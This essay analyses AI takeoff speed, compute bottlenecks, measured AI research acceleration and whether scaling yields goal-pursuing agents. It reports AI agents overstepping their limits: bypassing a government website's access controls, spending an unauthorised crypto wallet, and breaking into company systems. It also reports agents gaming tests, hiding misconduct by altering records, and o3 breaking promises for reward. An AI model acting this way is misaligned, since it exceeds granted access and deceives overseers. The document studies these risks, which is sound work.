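Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as the effort people and machines put into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Those who expect language models to take off quickly usually assume that improvement will be hard and that AI will supply an immense amount of effort. Byrnes assumes ordinary effort and a system that is very easy to improve. He compares the new design to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little to go far beyond it. Language models get much of the way to human level by imitating human text, so their quick progress to that point is weak evidence of how fast they will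 improve afterward.

If Byrnes is right, the overhang already exists. Colossus 2 alone, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips, could run more than a million human-level AIs once somebody found the design, since each H100 is at least as powerful as a gaming chip. Companies built data centres like this for systems Byrnes considers crude. So brute force could contribute to a fast takeoff even if it doesn't produce the AI that takes off, because companies pursuing it build hardware that a better design could later use.

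Several of Byrnes's numbers rest on his own judgement about what the brain computes. He thinks the new design will need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. A thousandth of even GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is a third of the lowest estimate given earlier for what a brain computes in 20 years, and thousands of times less than Bostrom's upper estimate. If the brain makes fuller use of its synapses than Byrnes believes, training would need a data centre rather than a gaming chip, and only a handful of companies could attempt it, instead of the tens of thousands of people he expects.

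Results since 2025 have also made Byrnes's view of language models harder to defend. He wrote that imitating human text takes a model up to existing human knowledge, and that it's unclear how to make AI much better from there. Models have since proved new mathematics. This makes it more likely that language models will be good enough to discover the much better learning method he thinks exists, though it doesn't refute his claim that there is one. Byrnes disagrees with that prediction, and isn't sure it matters, because he is mainly worried about what happens after the discovery.

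Critics can also question whether a simple core implies low resistance. The rules of backpropagation fit on a page, yet companies needed decades of work on data, hardware and training methods to turn them into useful products. Byrnes answers that language models needed so many improvements because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute. He adds that neuroscientists have already published around 100,000 papers on the brain's details, and he expects those details to make sense once someone understands the outline.

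### Does a pause build an overhang?

Some people who fear an overhang have concluded that AI companies should go faster. If the most capable AIs always need a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can make it possible to run thousands of them at once, and society gets time to adapt to each step. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023. Sandberg considered a similar idea in 2010, writing that anyone who feared a late, sharp takeoff might try to remove the limits on software early. He doubted that anyone could, because if there were an easy way to do it, someone would already be trying it.

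The argument is strongest for a pause that covers only software. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold if governments stopped companies from training larger models for five years while chip factories kept running. The first company to resume could then run 64 times as many copies of its next model as it could have without the pause. A technology once limited by hardware would have a hardware overhang, removing the main reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

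If the AI population would otherwise have grown 25-fold a year, a 64-fold increase in hardware is equivalent to only about 16 months of ordinary growth, arriving all at once. The jump would be much larger if researchers spent the five years finding better methods on small computers and nobody applied them. It would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't train larger models. That seems likely, since they buy chips to train and run larger models.

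Hardware progress could also be slowed deliberately. Sandberg raised this possibility but thought it would be very hard to arrange, because few people would make a large sacrifice to guard against a breakthrough they didn't expect.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the case for racing "a pretty bad argument", mainly because racing doesn't remove the overhang. An AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computing power might still discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter AIs run on the same machines. Even without such discoveries, hardware becomes free when training ends. They also see no reason why meeting more capable AIs sooner would teach people to make them safe. Altman went on to build far more hardware, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as proof that he had only wanted an excuse. His conduct is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, but there is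 a practical problem with it, because companies that race to use up the available hardware also give investors a reason to pay for more.

The two sides agree more than they seem to about what causes the danger, since both would be alarmed if chips accumulated while methods were held back. They disagree about whether anyone would use the time gained from a pause to make AI safer. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware the next design needs, limits on large training runs would do little to prevent a sharp takeoff.

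### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

A million AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and the tests would run on the same chips as the researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled what happens when the amount of hardware is fixed and only the algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

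*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, which includes both people and AI copies. *F* combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort, and θ is a constant. As the algorithms get better, further percentage improvements get harder to find if the exponent φ is below 1 and easier if it is above 1. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same hardware run more AI copies, so a rise in *A* increases *L*, which creates the feedback loop.

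The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. One input can readily replace the other when σ is above 1. Below 1, both are needed together, so a shortage of compute eventually limits what a large supply of labour can produce.

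The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays the same, if the two start with equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Effort after a 1,000-fold rise in labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.583 | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.893 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu derive the exact condition for an explosion in each case. It is φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 if σ equals 1, and φ > 1 if σ is below 1, where γ is the weight of compute. For example, with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the left-hand sides are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5. These returns to research would therefore produce an explosion only if σ were above 1, meaning that AI labour could readily replace compute.

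If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1, which is a very demanding condition. It would mean that a fixed number of human researchers with fixed computers would already be enough for an explosion, because each improvement would make the next one easier in percentage terms. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ is based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, which made it possible to measure how far the companies shifted towards compute. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

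The other version of the model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The number of experiments near full scale that a company can afford then matters, rather than raw compute. The estimate changes to σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though an elasticity can't be negative. In this version, a million more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

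Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments each company could run, one of the two inputs in the second version. It also means that only changes in staff numbers can affect the estimate of σ once they control for training compute.

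The first version's result depends on how compute is priced. When Whitfill and Wu recalculated the price another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line. They still describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. But the dividing line matters less than the conditions suggest. At σ = 0.893, an unlimited explosion is impossible, yet research effort could still rise more than 300-fold before the shortage of compute stopped it, which may be enough for a fast takeoff.

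The main disagreement between the two versions is over whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. The success of scaling laws suggests that small experiments are often informative. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage is modest in small runs, so a company that relied on them could have missed its value.

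A brute-force arrival would make a fast takeoff harder. By assumption, the builders' system needed nearly all their hardware, so a full-scale test of a new method would occupy the whole cluster for another 100 days, during which they couldn't run the million copies. They would have to divide the chips between AI researchers and those researchers' experiments, and takeoff would be fast only if the biggest improvements showed up in small tests.

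### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

By autumn 2026 there was some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

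The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models to the data lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the most important steps, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

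Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a far greater speed-up in the researchers' own work. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't changed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour (3²). Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so after several months of faster progress Cotra puts the figure at about ten.

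Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. No amount of hiring could do this, so it is not the same as giving each researcher nine assistants. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. This is surprisingly close to her estimate, though people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

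Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives a reason why gains in one part of research may not carry over to the whole. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, and every result still needs the other half, even instant and free coding can at most double output. A tenfold gain requires AI to help with nearly everything, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes the assumption that compute for experiments stayed the same. A company whose researchers have become much more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because otherwise their ideas would have to wait to be tested. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone takes about 7.4 times the labour, but only three times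 the labour if compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that, after accounting for the added compute, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since experiments and final training runs are different uses of a company's chips.

If Tadepalli is right, hardware still limits the feedback loop, and a company can speed up its research only as fast as it can supply chips for experiments. If METR's 80 per cent is closer to the truth, labour can partly replace compute, which would count against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.) But METR's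 outlook covers only about a year, and researchers might not notice a shortage of compute until they had many more ideas than their chips could test.

Cotra and Mowshowitz both observe that a naive extrapolation puts extremely powerful AI less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that research keeps accelerating. Suppose AI research now runs at twice its old speed, and each further year's worth of progress at the old rate doubles the speed again. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after it three months, the next six weeks, and so on. The total never exceeds 12 months, and the later part of the takeoff lasts only days. But a doubling at one company is also consistent with the speed staying at double, in which case ten years' worth of progress takes five years and the takeoff is slow.

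A company's staff may also find it hard to tell which future they are in. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The timing of this acceleration supports Christiano's side of the argument about overhangs. Anthropic's models were already speeding up research while they still needed people to direct them, so the company has been using some of its spare hardware before reaching human-level AI, as he would expect. That makes a jump from an unremarkable system to a superhuman one within days less likely by this route. But the acceleration could still become very fast, and a takeoff that began with two years of gradually quickening research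 could end with months in which nobody had time to react.

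## Would more hardware alone produce an AI that pursues goals?

Premise 5 of the brute-force argument is that the crude system will be a dangerous agent. But a system can be capable of harm without any tendency to cause it, and experiments can measure capability and tendency separately. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained language models on examples of code that passes its tests by exploiting faults in them. When prompted to look for such exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent of those in a new set, which covered 13 kinds missing from the training. Without the prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the tests in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen, which has more parameters, did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

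### What a predictor learns

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token of existing text. Suppose the text includes many stories in which someone offers a clerk a bribe, and the clerk refuses in 70 per cent of them. A model that gives refusal a probability of 70 per cent has an average loss of 0.61 on the outcome. A model that gives it 99 per cent has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very high on the stories in which the clerk accepts. Training therefore moves the model towards 70 per cent. More compute helps the model use details that make one ending likelier in a particular story. But an agent that wanted clerks to be honest would choose refusal every time, and pretraining would penalise it for that.

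Pretraining also doesn't train the model to influence anything. The next token is already in the file, so a prediction can't change it, and gradient descent never favours a prediction for its consequences. Faster computers have similarly improved weather forecasts without giving any forecasting program a preference about the weather.

The scaling laws for pretraining therefore support premise 1 (that hardware can substitute for understanding) much better than they support premise 5. A much larger pretrained model would presumably contain far more information about how to carry out a plan. But if someone asked it for a plan, it would produce one that was likely to appear at that point in a text.

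### Turning a predictor into an agent

The simplest way to make a predictor act is to give it tools. A short program scans the model's output for commands, runs them, and adds the results to the text, which the model then continues. This loop needs hardly any extra hardware. If the text so far describes an engineer repairing a fault, the most likely continuation is the next step of the repair, and the program carries it out.

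A predictor in such a loop is a poor agent because its mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a task of 50 steps succeeds only 8 per cent of the time. If each step has a 99.5 per cent chance, the task succeeds 78 per cent of the time. Developers use reinforcement learning to get that kind of improvement.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the standard definition of reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If refusing the bribe earns 1 and accepting it earns 0, the best policy is to refuse every time, no matter how often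 clerks accepted in the original stories.

For long tasks, the reward often comes only at the end. When a 50-step attempt succeeds, training makes all 50 steps more likely, including those that were useful only because of what they made possible later. This gives the model practice at choosing actions for their consequences, which pretraining doesn't provide.

Extra chips would make reinforcement learning go faster or further, but builders would still have to decide what earns the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that reward design matters more if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing behaviours, since the reward then determines which ones get sharpened.

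### Why scale might lead to agents anyway

Companies have good reasons to make that choice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that people would not be satisfied with AI that only gives advice. A company whose system has to wait for a person to read and carry out its advice will be slower than a competitor that lets its system act. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a hard question. Events have largely supported him. Reasoning models spend more computation on some questions than others, and teams of agents produced the large formal proofs of 2026.

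The best reply is that companies will build agents but don't need to give them open-ended goals. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, could provide very general abilities. A company that wants its accounts done gains nothing from a program that keeps pursuing goals after the accounts are finished. I find this convincing about what companies would ask for, though the systems they get may not match their requests exactly.

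*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains how training could produce an AI that pursues goals. Training selects networks by their results. A network may do well because it has learned a separate rule for each kind of task, or because it contains a general planner that works out which action best serves some goal. If both kinds of network get the same results, training does not favor the first. Training also does not check the planner's goal, which could differ from what the builders intended and still produce good results during training.

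Their simple model shows when training would favour the planner. Training has *P* units of improvement to spend on *N* kinds of task. It puts *x* units into a planner, which helps with every task, and divides the rest among rules that each help with only one:

benefit per task = f(*x*) + (*P* − *x*)/*N*

Here f(*x*) is how much the planner helps. Suppose, for example, that f(*x*) is the square root of *x* and *P* is 100.

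| Kinds of task | Best amount for the planner | Left for separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 |

The best amount to give the planner is *N*²/4, regardless of *P*, as long as training has enough compute to reach it. With ten kinds of task, raising *P* from 100 to 1,000 still leaves 25 units for the planner and puts the other 975 into separate rules. So greater variety favours a planner, while more compute does so only if training previously had too little to reach the best amount. Real networks have limited room for separate rules, however, so a planner may be more attractive in practice than the formula implies.

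The reply to Hubinger's argument is that a system can get good results without having anything like a single goal. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) describes a model as a collection of computations that particular contexts activate and that training strengthens or weakens. He quotes an example, based on Alex Turner's work, of an AI that grabs whatever looks like trash near the centre of its view. This AI could collect trash reliably without having a clean room as its goal. For a narrow system, this description seems more natural than one based on a single goal, but it becomes less convincing as the number of tasks grows, because learning a separate pattern for every situation takes a lot of training.

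Pretraining itself may also bring a model close to pursuing goals, because much human text records people trying to get things. To predict the next move in a game between two strong chess players, a model has to work out something about which moves are good and what each player is trying to do. Lower loss therefore requires better models of agents, and a network that contains them may need only a prompt or a little further training to behave like an agent.

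A novelist can plot a murder without wanting anyone dead. Similarly, a model that predicts text has to model the detective and the victim as well as the murderer, and getting better at this doesn't determine which of them it will resemble when it acts. But knowing about a behaviour and adopting it are less separate than this comparison implies. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat for reward, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower how much the model cheated. Their results, which they called preliminary, suggest that learning to predict text can change what a model tends to do, even if nobody rewards it for anything.

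### Reward-seeking in one training run

Reinforcement learning can teach the wrong aim even when the reward seems right. In one case, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A language model can similarly learn to aim for high scores from the automated grader that evaluates its attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model seeking high scores behaves just like an obedient one.

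In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a grader's preferences influenced models more than users' preferences did. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred, for example, single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed an AI obeying either side, so if both copies then wrote code in the style they believed the grader liked, the grader's preferences influenced the model more than the users' did.

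The researchers tested three neutral points of coding style and set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which served as a control. Testing six pairs on three styles in two directions required 36 trained copies of each model. They did this for four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

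On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. If training had only made the model quicker to act on anything it read, the gaps among the other three should have grown too. However, the shift toward the grader was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

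The researchers then tried the method on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its programming task. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
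|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. But the late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. So in this experiment, reinforcement learning made o3's honesty depend much more on what the model thought would earn a reward, which doesn't show that it made o3 dishonest across the board. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

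This is the best direct evidence that training can produce an aim its builders didn't choose. Its main weaknesses are that it covers a single run and mostly short programming tasks. The method also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. This gap is important for premise 5 because the second kind of model would have goals that outlast the task.

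### Was the cause compute, the kind of training or its variety?

The four versions of o3 were the same network at successive stages of training, so its size can't explain the change. Later versions had used more compute, but all of the extra went into reinforcement learning. Nobody compared them with a copy trained with the same extra compute on text prediction, so the result is about the effect of more reinforcement learning and provides little evidence about the effect of more hardware alone.

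Højmark's team got better evidence about the effect of the kind of training from two models supplied by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for any code that passed its tests, and they had learned to edit the tests. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained this way. In Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, it rose only from 2 to 15. If model size explained the effect, Kimi should have shown a stronger one.

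*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* supports the same conclusion. Models placed in four kinds of environment with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

However, reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, but didn't find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a negative result with their method can be ambiguous, because they had to adjust the documents and training a good deal before it worked reliably. Still, there is now one clear case for the general claim that reinforcement learning creates reward-seekers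 and one against it.

Variety in the training tasks could explain such differences. Suppose a company can run 10,000 practice attempts. If all of them use one task, the model gets 10,000 chances to learn that task's tricks. If the company spreads them over 1,000 tasks, the model gets only ten chances to learn each task's tricks, but all 10,000 attempts let it practice the habit of working out what the grader will check.

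Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a way to test explanations like this one. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Hubinger's formula gives much the same answer about planners, though by a different argument. The toy model also suggests that a low starting chance of reward-seeking may not offer much protection, because enough extra variety can still make it dominant by the end of training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking becomes dominant and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each time the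 starting chance falls by some fixed factor, multiplying the variety by another fixed factor therefore makes up for it. How large those factors are in a commercial training run is unknown.

A model can also pick up bad tendencies by imitation. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on example answers without reinforcement learning. It resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test, and they traced this largely to the model that had written the examples. Filtering out the examples that seemed responsible often didn't remove such behaviour. If one model acquires a habit through reinforcement learning, later models trained on its answers could therefore pick it up with little computation.

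The same sort of training can encourage better habits. OpenAI rewarded a model for showing traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and the model then did better on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models.

The evidence is strongest that the kind of training matters, meaning which behavior is rewarded and whether the grader detects cheating. The case that variety matters is mostly theoretical so far, but the theory is good, and it is worrying because companies have strong reasons to train on as many kinds of task as they can. Compute doesn't supply a goal itself, but it allows longer and more varied training, so more hardware would make goal-directed AI more likely if companies used it this way.

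### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

Outside the laboratory tests, the best evidence is OpenAI's published list of cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent doing a research task got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both agents wrote down doubts about going ahead before they did so.

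These look like cases of over-persistence, in which an agent keeps trying to complete its task after it should have stopped. The agent had no use for the hospital data or the payment beyond its task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models mathematically how this can happen. In this model, an agent learns to weigh the value of completing a task against people's approval. If the task has any positive weight, a large enough value for completing it will outweigh everything else, even in situations where people never reward the action. Practice in environments where only the task counts can also undo what the agent learned from people, though this takes proportionally longer if the agent learned more from them.

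OpenAI's graders may have made such behaviour more common. In the hospital case, the model that graded the agent's work didn't consistently treat the unauthorised access as a problem, and marked some of the answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. In an October case, a grading model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

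A few incidents are harder to attribute to persistence. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI found that its agents had broken into parts of the company's own systems to cheat on tests or gain more freedom of movement. Some shared information on how to get in, and some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered a September batch of incidents that included the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". An agent with plans of its own might do all these things, but so could one that cared only about its current task, because more freedom of movement helps with almost any task and hiding a cheat protects the score it earned.

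An agent would give better evidence of a lasting goal if it pursued the same end across unrelated tasks, kept going after its owners had cancelled the work, or gave up reward now to gain influence later. The cases described here don't show any of that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an agent that wants a high reward only on the current episode, the single attempt that training scores. That kind of motive, together with over-persistence, would explain nearly everything in these incidents. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the misbehaviour of current AI "still somewhat incoherent", but finds that it increasingly resembles an effort to do well in training and tests.

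Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's descriptions of its own models. The collection leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but METR had very little information about many of the cases. Such lists can't show how often agents misbehave. SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI's view that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment, so a company may have a longer list just because it looks harder.

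An agent can be dangerous without a lasting goal, because if it will get round any obstacle to finish its task, it in effect has a goal until the task is over. OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause a long-running session and alert the user, which should be enough if the agent accepts the interruption. Over-persistence is a very different problem from a lasting goal when a task takes an hour, but if the owners tell an agent to run a company for ten years, they should worry about both for most of the same reasons.

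## Is an AI built by brute force harder to make safe than one built by design?

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concludes that people who want AI to turn out well should not, on balance, welcome faster computers, partly because cheap computing favours brute force.

*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's argument that faster hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let builders succeed with less understanding. They would then be more likely to use brute-force methods, which probably adds to the danger. A larger hardware overhang would also speed up the intelligence explosion, leaving people less time to respond and less chance of limiting the computers an AI could reach. Small projects would have a better chance of building machine intelligence first, and Bostrom expects them to care less about safety. He sees some advantage in a faster explosion, because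 it makes a singleton (a single decision-maker with no serious rivals) more likely. He also says better hardware made the Internet possible, which has helped people study these risks, but he thinks existing computers may already be good enough for that.

The conclusion depends on whose interests count. Bostrom reaches it from an impersonal perspective, which doesn't favour people already alive over those who might live later. Someone who cares only about people alive now has a reason to prefer speed, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying in the next century.

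Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the post records, thought Bostrom might be underrating the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of an alien civilisation, so something seems to stop planets from producing civilisations that spread. Runaway AI is probably not the obstacle, because it would probably spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. Some other danger may therefore lie ahead. A commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then remain on their planet.

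### Easier to build, no easier to aim

None of these objections affects the argument that AI is more dangerous when its builders understand it less. Yudkowsky made this argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He used "Friendly AI" for a system whose makers had successfully given it the motives they intended. He feared that people would succeed at AI but fail at Friendliness, whereas failing at both would not be a disaster. More computing power makes AI easier, but he saw no obvious reason why it would make Friendliness easier. Better hardware therefore makes it easier to build AI without Friendliness.

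He illustrated the problem with a US Army story that he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs were all from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

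The researchers' test ruled out luck, because a network that guessed would have had one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of sorting all 100 photographs correctly. But a tank detector and a cloud detector would both have had perfect scores, so the test gave no evidence about which one the researchers had built. Neither more photographs from the same days nor a bigger computer would have helped.

Yudkowsky worried about the same mistake in an AI's goals. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then making human happiness their basic value. While such a machine was weak, it could get smiling faces only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if its network put them in the same category as real ones. By then its builders might no longer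 be able to correct it.

Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank story doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. In his scheme, the machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, then use the happiness it recognised to guide its actions. AI companies now do something similar when they train one network to predict which answers people will approve of and use its scores to train another. This corrects many errors, but only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

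### What human text supplies

Training on 100 photographs didn't require the tank classifier to distinguish tanks from clouds. Language models are trained on trillions of words, which describe tanks in all weathers and happy people who aren't smiling, and a model couldn't predict that text well without distinguishing these things. Current models can explain why a galaxy of tiny smiling faces wouldn't be good for humanity, though nobody programmed in that answer. Brute force, applied to human writing, produced a concept that Yudkowsky expected to be very hard to specify.

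He had anticipated part of this reply. People often told him that a clever AI would surely know what its makers meant. He answered that builders don't hand the code to the AI to check, because "the code is the AI", and it will do whatever the code makes it do. Similarly, a language model can know exactly what its developers want while its training rewards something else. The late version of o3, for example, had the concept of honesty but based its own honesty on what it thought the grader wanted.

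Human concepts still make the task smaller, because builders no longer have to define human wellbeing from nothing. They have to train the model to act on the concept it already has, and then find out whether they succeeded. The tank problem returns in that second step, since a model whose goal is people's wellbeing and a model whose goal is a high score may pass all the same tests.

### Practising on smaller models

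In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AI" for general AI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, mostly by scaling up existing methods. He thought this was a real possibility and a convenient one for safety research. Researchers can't test a design that hasn't been invented, but if the eventual system will use today's methods, they can look for its faults in today's models. A safety technique that fails on a small model then gives them an early warning.

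This reverses Bostrom's argument. A crude method is at least familiar, and years of experiments on weaker versions may give builders a practical understanding of it before the dangerous version arrives. In the reward-seeking experiments, for example, researchers saw the tendency grow between an early and a late version of the same model.

The reply is weakest for faults that smaller models don't have. Suppose a model can deceive its developers only if it recognises a test, works out what the developers want to see, and keeps its story consistent. If it manages each of these 10 per cent of the time, independently, it succeeds in one attempt in 1,000, and researchers could easily miss it. At 50 per cent each, it succeeds in one attempt in eight, and at 90 per cent each, it succeeds 73 per cent of the time. The deception would seem to appear suddenly even though each ability improved gradually.

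Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment (goals or tendencies a model's developers don't want) is unlikely. This is Christiano's argument applied in practice. But the report also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Is a large system easier to control?

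Another reply to Bostrom is that brute force is hard to hide. Anyone using 1,000 times as much compute as a good design would need must also have the chips, electricity and money for it, and governments can see all of these. Gwern Branwen's 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that only a few, very expensive factories make the most advanced chips, so states could regulate them. He was writing about delaying brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer, but the argument applies to any AI that needs a lot of hardware.

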